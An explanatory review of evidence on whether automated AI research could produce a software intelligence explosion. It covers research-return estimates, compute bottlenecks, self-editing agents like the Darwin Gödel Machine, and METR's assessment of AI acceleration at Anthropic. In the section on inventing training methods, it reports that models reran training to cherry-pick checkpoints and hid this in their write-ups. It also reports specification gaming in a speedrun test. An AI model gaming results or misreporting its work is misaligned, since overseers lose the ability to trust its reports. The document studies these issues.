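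The speed of progress depends heavily on r. Suppose software first doubles in a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even with r at 0.7, where each doubling takes longer than the last, progress would be fast for a while, starting from AI that could already do everything a human researcher does.

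r can be above 1 even though the product is 0.6 today, because the two figures describe different situations. In the spending formula, AI labour's share would reach 100 percent under full automation with no other costs. With a return to research of 1, the product would then be between 1 and 2, similar to Epoch AI's figure for image recognition. In practice, some of the budget would still go on experiments. Epoch AI also attributes to human researchers progress that growing compute helped them make, so its estimates of r may be too high for a period when compute isn't growing.

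### When copies cannot replace a better design

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to any formula in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Such a formula implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The formula for effective AI labour has this flaw because a large enough K makes up for any shortfall in C.

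Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. An AI's capability is the share of these tasks it can do, and people have to do the rest. Its efficiency is the amount of work it does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency, so Tadepalli still assumes that more copies can make up for lower quality within a single task.

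In this model, extra copies can raise research output only up to a limit. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well progress on one task can make up for slow progress on another, unlimited copies of an AI that can do half the tasks would raise output only about sixfold. The limit is about 62 times for an AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks, and about 370 times for one that can do 90 percent. Once a lab has enough copies to come close to its limit, a redesign that lets AI do more of the tasks is worth more than any number of extra copies. This is the best support the economic models give Yudkowsky's side of the argument.

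But if an AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the lab has to spread the same compute over more work. Tadepalli finds that self-sustaining acceleration needs gains in both abilities and efficiency, each with a return above 1, and that a high return on one cannot make up for too low a return on the other.

The estimated efficiency return is 1.07, because the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading labs grew about 2.4-fold. The 95 percent range, from 0.45 to 2.52, extends well to both sides of the threshold. The estimated capability return is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software. In METR's set of tasks, each doubling of the horizon would let AI take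 over about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. This calculation relies on length being what makes a task hard for AI. If AI still can't do a short task such as choosing which experiment to run, the estimate of the capability return is too high.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. In 49 percent of them, both returns were above 1, though Tadepalli says this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. So an AI may well gain abilities that no number of copies could supply, but its progress could still depend on how fast the compute needed to run it falls.

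### Which inputs make the estimates differ

| Estimate | Who does the research | Result (threshold is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | People with help from AI | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | People with help from AI | About 0.6 |
| Tadepalli | AI takes over a growing share | 1.07 for efficiency, 3.45 for capability |
| Eth and Davidson | AI alone | Probably above 1 (1.4 for image recognition) |

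Most of the spread in the estimates comes from how much of the research AI does. They rise down the table as AI takes over more of the work, which we would expect if they all describe roughly the same process at different stages.

The speed of algorithmic progress matters nearly as much, and published estimates of it vary widely. For one stage of training, they range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to about threefold, and one estimate for all improvements together is tenfold. If everything else in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration stayed the same, progress of 1.5-fold a year would give a product of about 0.2 and tenfold progress would give about 1.2, so the choice of estimate could lead a reader to Naam's conclusion or the opposite one.

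Tadepalli's simulations show the same sensitivity. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest did. Knowing the true rate of progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. The labs have much of the missing data, since they know how much compute they have used to train each model since 2024, which outsiders mostly have to guess.

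## Could a shortage of compute for experiments stop the gains?

AI researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and training takes chips. Someone who expects a soft takeoff can therefore accept that AI will soon propose all the ideas and write all the code, and still argue that research will go only as fast as its experiments. Neither a million copies nor one brilliant AI would add chips to a lab's data centre. Better planning would save some compute at first, but once a lab had cut the waste, progress would slow again because later improvements are harder to find and each takes more experiments.

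Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues against this objection but still ranks it as the best one available.

AI companies spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about 10 percent went to final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went mainly to experiments in a broad sense, including tests at various scales, basic research, synthetic data (training data that AI models generate) and models that OpenAI never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, with final runs taking 12 percent of research compute spending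 at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax.

This split doesn't prove that experiments limit progress. OpenAI may have needed nearly all of its experiments, or a better researcher might have learned as much for half the money. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the leaders can skip many experiments because it already knows which ideas worked. MiniMax's higher share fits that explanation, but Z.ai's does not.

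### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Butter and oil are substitutes in most cooking. Taxis and drivers are complements, since a company with ten taxis gains little from a hundredth driver. The objection depends on research labour and experimental compute being complements.

The usual way to express this is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

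F = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

F is research effort, K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a).

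Suppose compute (K) and research labour (L) both start at 1 and have equal weight, and labour then rises tenfold while compute stays the same. If labour substitutes easily for compute (σ = 2, so ρ = 0.5), research effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or 4.3 times its starting level. If it substitutes poorly (σ = 0.5, so ρ = −1), effort rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or only 1.8 times. The table shows the effect of further increases in labour.

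| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

The formula gives the same result whether the extra labour comes from ten times as many copies or from a redesign that lets each copy do the work of ten. A shortage of compute for experiments therefore limits redesign as much as copying, unless a better design also gets more out of each experiment.

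Even in the middle case, where σ is 1 and the gains from adding labour have no ceiling, the need for compute makes a hard takeoff less likely. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending at a leading lab. If so, 1 percent more labour raises research effort by only a third of a percent. This reduces their central estimates of the return to research, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI, to about 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli's estimates, which were above the threshold, leave out experimental compute.

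### What the spending of AI companies suggests

One estimate of σ for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit AI progress to five or six times its present speed, however many AI researchers a lab had. But AI research may not resemble manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. They collected figures on staff numbers, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. If a company keeps its costs down, its ratio of compute to staff should respond to the relative price of the two, and the strength of that response gives σ.

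They ran this calculation in two ways. The first used research compute as the input and gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second used the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and gave −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

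The results differ because the price of compute and the price of a frontier-scale experiment moved in opposite directions. Suppose compute becomes 30 percent cheaper in a year while the largest models come to need three times as much of it. The cost of an experiment at the largest scale then about doubles. Over the period, compute took a growing share of the companies' spending. Compute was getting cheaper relative to staff when measured per operation, so the companies seem to have substituted it for staff. But it was getting more expensive when measured per frontier-scale experiment, and the companies spent a growing share on it anyway, as buyers do when they can't do without something.

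Whitfill and Wu conclude that a rapid software takeoff is at least possible if the first result is right. If the second is right, a takeoff would require each improvement to make the next one so much easier to find that a fixed staff of humans could also have started it. They consider this fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption gives every company the same number of frontier-scale experiments every year, so one of the second calculation's two inputs has no measured variation. The estimates would still hold if the true ratio was different but constant, but the second could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over the decade. The first estimate falls to 0.89,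 on the other side of the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

There is also a historical argument against the second result. Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of frontier-scale experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it apparently hasn't. This is a good argument unless the growth of training runs itself produced much of the progress.

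### Progress that depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To trace the gain, they trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to a newer kind of network, improved it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

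Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that help more when a developer uses more compute. The largest was the switch from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text one token at a time, to transformers, which process many tokens at once. In the experiments, a modern transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to 2023 training budgets and estimated that the switch alone had increased efficiency by a factor of 352.

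The other change, known as Chinchilla, corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training text. It contributed a factor of 3.7 at that scale, and the remaining changes counted contributed a combined factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,400-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, algorithms can seem to improve when nobody has discovered anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains ever larger transformers of the same design. Its algorithms get 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but don't improve at all when compared with ordinary transformers. If compute stopped growing, these apparent gains would stop too, and any further progress would have to come from new discoveries.

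Those discoveries might also be harder to make, because an idea that works only in large models can look useless in a small test. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) accept in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that scale-dependent gains may have inflated estimates of the return to research.

The estimate relies on a long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the compute budgets of 2023 were many thousands of times larger than any Gundlach and colleagues used. They also ran no experiments on training data. Their analysis stops at 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, which one estimate equates to a tenfold increase in training compute.

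Their result also gives some support to Yudkowsky's side. One change of architecture, the transformer, accounts for 72 percent of the measured gain, which is close to the "lumpy design" that Hanson listed among the conditions for one competitor to pull far ahead. Google didn't pull far ahead because it published the transformer and its competitors used it too. An AI that found the next such change inside a company might keep it there.

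The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI thinks that sustaining the growth of training runs would require dramatic economic changes. In a soft takeoff, new chips would ease the shortage over time. A hard takeoff would be over before many of them arrived, so a lab would have to manage with roughly the compute it had at the start.

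### Getting more from each experiment

The best reply to the objection is that a better AI would need less compute to learn the same thing. It could choose its experiments more carefully, predict their results, run them at a smaller scale or make them more efficient.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. In eight AI research tasks, a model or a human expert decided what to try and what to conclude from the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. The best human expert on each task typically needed 2.3 times as much chip time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 percent range 1.15 to 4.37). For leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

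This reply favours redesign, because a model with better judgement would learn more from the same chips, while more copies of a model with poor judgement would mostly propose more poor experiments. In the earlier example with σ at 0.5, ten times the labour raised research effort 1.8-fold, and unlimited labour could only double it. If the AIs' better judgement also made each hour of compute worth 2.3 hours, the same tenfold increase in labour would raise research effort 3.7-fold.

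However, Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check, and none came near the scale of a frontier model. A factor of two also means taking half the time on the same chip, not needing half as many chips. The models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. Models have recently improved mostly in how quickly they reach an expert's result, and much less in how far they go beyond it.

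Predicting an experiment's result could save the compute needed to run it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues asked leading models which of two research ideas would work better, and the models did no better than chance.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, found that a model ranked new ideas much more accurately when it was shown records of earlier experiments. They collected 2,653 records, which had taken about 172,000 H100-hours to produce. Across five research settings, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.51 without records to 0.77 with them. In a further test, an AI could run only 24 experiments, and its best improvement was about 16 percent larger when it had records from the same setting.

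In one of these settings, having the records mattered more than which model was used. Across 13 models, the correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst model with records beat the best one without. Letting one model think much longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. This supports Hanson's view that ability depends largely on knowledge. It also favours copying more than redesign, because any number of unchanged copies can read the same records. But someone has to run the experiments first, so the lab with the most compute would probably also have the best records.

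Running smaller experiments would also help if their results held for large models. In Whitfill and Wu's example, a lab can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth the size of its largest model, so it can run a thousand times as many as it could at full size. But this is a one-time gain. To remove the bottleneck, the lab would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller experiments.

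In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for balancing model size and data, which the Chinchilla paper later corrected. The rule was wrong partly because they extrapolated from models that were too small. Redesign has no clear advantage in avoiding such errors, since many copies could also look for better ways to extrapolate. Either approach would still need some large training runs to check the extrapolations.

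A redesign can make training more efficient, which copying can't do. If it halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the lab can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. If it also halves the compute needed to run AI researchers, the lab can double both experiments and researchers, and research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu answer that the lab would use the same gain to train a more capable model on all its chips. An experiment at the new frontier would then take as many chips as one at the old frontier did. More efficient training therefore gets around the shortage only if the lab can keep learning from experiments on models well below the frontier.

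Forethought argues that the economic estimates also miss the effect of smarter researchers, because they come from industries that hired more workers rather than smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee. From this and other guesses about what abundant labour could do, Forethought concludes that progress could probably become at least 30 times as fast with no extra chips.

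With a ceiling of about 30, a hundred times as much labour would still make progress about six times as fast, compared with ten times without one. A shortage of compute would then do little to prevent a takeoff from starting but could stop it later. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could add the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

### Experiments that could settle it

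Ho and Whitfill think researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further work on theory and historical data. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to groups of researchers and comparing how much each group discovers. If groups with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many improvements, the bottleneck would be weak. They also suggest testing methods that work in small models at a series of larger sizes. If most of the gains held at those sizes, labs could do much of their research with little compute.

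A third proposal is to vary algorithms and training data separately to see which has contributed more to progress. Ho and Whitfill would consider a software explosion less likely if most of the progress came from better data, which an AI may not be able to produce by thinking harder.

The random budgets would be expensive with human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI researchers instead. A lab could start from Jaffe and Sherburn's method and repeat the tasks with 4, 40 and 400 hours of chip time, using weaker and stronger models and different numbers of copies. The results would show whether better judgement or more copies makes up for more of the missing compute, at least on small problems.

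Tests at the frontier are harder to arrange, because checking whether an idea works at that scale takes a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest surveying research managers at these companies, which would be much cheaper. The managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

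## What have AI systems that rewrite their own code or training achieved?

Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, was the first known program to change its own rules, but it stopped making progress. Since 2025 researchers have built many systems in which a language model does the rewriting, and measured the results far more carefully than Lenat could.

To inform the takeoff dispute, an experiment should compare the redesigned system with the original given the same extra compute, because the original might have done as well with more copies or attempts. It should also show whether later rounds of redesign gain more or less than earlier ones. Most of the experiments below do only part of this.

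### The program around the model

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the scaffolding around a language model but doesn't change the model's weights. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries each change and measures the result.

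It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a short program with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other edits files, but only by overwriting a whole file at once. Each round then has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but weak agents also have a chance.
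2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and another 140 if it ranks among the best.
5. Any new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

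After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. The original agent had solved 20 percent of them, and the leading open-source agent designed by people solved 51 percent. On Polyglot, a benchmark of shorter exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

Most of the useful changes were practical. Later agents could view a few lines of a file or replace a single phrase. They could also make several attempts at a task and have another model choose the best. Part of the gain may therefore come from extra attempts, which the original agent could have made too. Zhang and colleagues did not test the original with the same number of attempts per task, and the better agents generally cost more to run.

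One control tested whether it helps to have better agents do the editing. In that control, the original agent made every edit. The table compares this control with two others and the full system.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
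| Archive keeps only the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

On SWE-bench, a version whose editor never improved gained 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so self-editing added 11. Removing the archive left almost no gain. People designed the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the system could not change either. The fixed part of the search therefore seems to have mattered more than the part that improved itself.

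There is still some evidence that the system became better at redesign. In the full system, 51 percent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the original agent made every edit. Gains also tapered off early in that control, while the full system kept finding improvements. However, Zhang and colleagues report no acceleration over the 80 rounds, and they leave open whether the gains would have continued in a longer run.

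Luck inflates some of these scores, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that happened to do well. The best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search but only 30.7 percent on the whole benchmark. The original agent scored about 14 percent on both, so the gain was 24 points on the search tasks and 16.5 on the whole benchmark. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole advantage of self-editing, since three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent and varied by only a few points.

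Zhang and colleagues also tested the redesigned programs with other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older model with the original program, solving 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, but it solved 59.5 percent with the redesigned one. On Polyglot, the redesigned program raised the same model's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. The search there had used o3-mini, and many of the changes may have fixed weaknesses that Claude didn't have.

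### The same money spent on copies

The full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and the control in which the original agent made every edit cost about $10,000, so the comparison did not hold compute equal. With another $12,000, the control could have run for more rounds or started again from scratch, and might have closed some of the 11-point gap.

A lab could instead have spent the $22,000 on repeated attempts by the original agent. Zhang and colleagues estimate that running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, or nearly $6 a task. At that price, the original agent could have attempted each of 200 tasks about 19 times. Repeated attempts can greatly raise success rates when automatic tests pick out the good ones, so this might have come close to the redesigned agent's score.

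But a lab pays for a redesign only once, while it pays for repeated attempts on every task. Suppose the original agent needs five attempts to match one attempt by the redesigned agent. If an attempt costs the same for both, the redesign saves about $23 a task and pays for itself after about 940 tasks. If the redesigned agent costs twice as much to run, the break-even point rises to about 1,260 tasks. A company whose agents work on thousands of tasks a day would recover the cost within a day, while someone with a hundred bugs to fix would spend less by buying more attempts.

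A fair experiment would give equal budgets to three systems: the original agent making repeated attempts, a search in which a fixed editor modifies the agents, and a search in which each agent edits itself. It would test all three on tasks not used in the search, and record each round's gain and the resources it used.

### Later systems that edit more of themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming tasks is also better at improving itself. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of self-improving agents, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, that this doesn't follow, because a system can keep producing better agents even if its method of improvement never gets better.

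*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants instead of only by its own score. A mediocre programmer can therefore be a better parent than a strong one if its descendants perform better. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task, so it needs no long search beforehand.

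Hyperagents, another system from 2026, can also edit the procedure it uses to make edits, which brings it closer to recursive self-improvement than the Darwin Gödel Machine. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this brought gains in several domains. But to measure how much of the gain came from changing that procedure, researchers would again need a control with a fixed procedure and the same budget.

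### Faster low-level code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) has improved software that its underlying model depends on. A person gives it instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system repeatedly draws earlier programs from a database, uses language models to modify them, compiles and scores the results, and returns the best correct ones to the database. It keeps some variety among the stored programs so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

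Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's matrix multiplication code 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's changes, so this is a case of an AI making its successor faster to train.

The loop is very weak, though. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1 percent saving equals about three days of ordinary progress. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a successor trained with 1 percent more effective compute would score less than a tenth of a point higher on the ECI, so it would hardly be better at finding the next saving. The same code also had little left to gain. Since a 23 percent speed-up saved only 1 percent overall, the code must have taken up about a twentieth of training time, and eliminating that time entirely would save only about 5 percent in total. To keep making gains,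 AlphaEvolve has to find other code to improve.

Google DeepMind compared the code AlphaEvolve produced for Gemini's training with code its engineers had tuned. On two mathematical problems, it also compared the full AlphaEvolve system with a version that restarted from the original program on each attempt. The full system did better with the same compute, which shows that building on earlier successes can beat starting over each time. In those tests, however, AlphaEvolve improved solutions to the problems, not the AI that was searching for them.

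A trial with human programmers gives a better idea of how much a stronger model helps with this kind of work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly given either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight working hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. With Fable 5, they took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial held human time equal but not compute, so it doesn't show whether more copies of Opus 4.6 could have made up the difference.

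### New training methods

A new training method can change what a model learns, whereas faster code only makes training cheaper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether AI can invent such a method. Working without internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new method for the later stage of training and beat a strong existing one.

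The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither model had seen. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning usually gives a model only one score for each attempt. If the model writes a program that crashes, it learns that it failed but not why. SDPO also uses the error message. The model rereads its attempt alongside the message, and training moves its ordinary behaviour towards what it would have written with that knowledge.

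Sol's method at first seemed to achieve 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only changes the task allowed, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best one, which can make random variation look like progress. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model during training), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them at all. This is a serious problem for self-improvement, because a system that builds on false gains may get worse while its reported scores rise. People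 can check the results, but then the system can improve only as fast as they can check.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without identifying it as SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. The models therefore had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

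The test sets a high bar, because SDPO is a published success that most human research projects would probably not match either. The test also provides little evidence about copying, because Owen and Bye did not compare one strong model with many copies of a weaker one on the same budget. No model used its new method to improve itself, so there was no second round of improvement to measure.

AI does better when it has a clear score to improve. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to shorten the time needed to train a small image classifier to 94 percent accuracy on one chip. Fable 5 did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it also did the most specification gaming (meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose). Testing whether more copies could make up for the difference would require giving the other two models many more attempts.

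Agents have more trouble when they have to design their own experiments and measures of success. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports on a benchmark that gives agents 12 hours and access to H100 chips for each of 25 such machine-learning problems. All five models tested fell below the target.

### Research without a score to improve

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. One concerned how to control language models' personas, and the other how a model for tables of data can detect unexpected new data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus chip time, to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

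They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five.

Both agents also finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would not have helped them much. More copies might have tried other approaches, but when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different scaffolding, they saw nearly all the same failures. This supports the claim that copies of a mediocre researcher share its blind spots, but only weakly, because the study covers two questions and five runs, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers.

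The agents could also send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. If AI can judge research better than it can do research, a lab could use those judgements to train a better AI researcher, a redesign that extra copies couldn't replace. But both papers were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

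### The weights

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the post-training (the stage after initial training) of a smaller model called Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol worked from a fairly vague prompt. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI said that Sol's work saved its researchers several weeks, but the models' technical documentation doesn't mention it.

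This is one of the clearest public cases of an AI training another commercial model, but Luna is smaller and cheaper than Sol, so training it was not a step towards a more capable successor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Judging Sol's contribution would require comparing Luna with a version post-trained by people, or by an older model with the same compute.

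SDPO allows a more direct comparison between changing a model's weights and running more attempts. Besides its use in ordinary training, it can update a model's weights after each failed attempt at a single hard problem. A model updated this way had the same chance of finding a solution as an unchanged model that made three times as many attempts. The advantage, according to *Test-Time Self-Distillation*, is that the model can keep learning from its failures after they no longer fit in its context.

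Updating the weights also takes compute, so making a third as many attempts saves less than two-thirds of the compute. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as writing one, so an attempt followed by an update takes about four times as much as an attempt alone, which cancels the saving. But chips train models more efficiently than they run them. With the efficiencies that Epoch AI assumes, updating the weights would be between slightly worse than making extra attempts and about twice as good. This is a small example of redesign, because people invented the method and each update was for one problem.

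None of these cases follows a leading model through several generations, each training the next. That would be the best test of whether gains grow or shrink, but it would be slow. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, and at that rate ten generations would take at least two and a half years. They suggest that repeatedly post-training the same model could avoid some of the delay. A lab could try this now with a small model. Each new version would get the same amount of compute to improve the next, and an unchanged copy of the first version would get that amount too, for comparison.

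## How much does AI now speed up AI research?

Outside such experiments, AI companies use their models for much of the work of building the next ones. Several have released figures on how much this helps, and in 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine its internal records.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

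The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make part of the speed-up an artefact, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

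Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single large jump can't explain the faster rise in Anthropic's scores once its unreleased models are included. Those models raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that scores jumped once, with Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise rose at the old rate.

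METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, though it thinks other factors influenced the first months, in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the increase started from 1.4 instead, AI alone would make progress 1.3 times as fast. People still direct the work, and METR found that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

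METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This is evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments is about to stop the gains. However, Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, along with METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and several other measures. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The public therefore has to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust.

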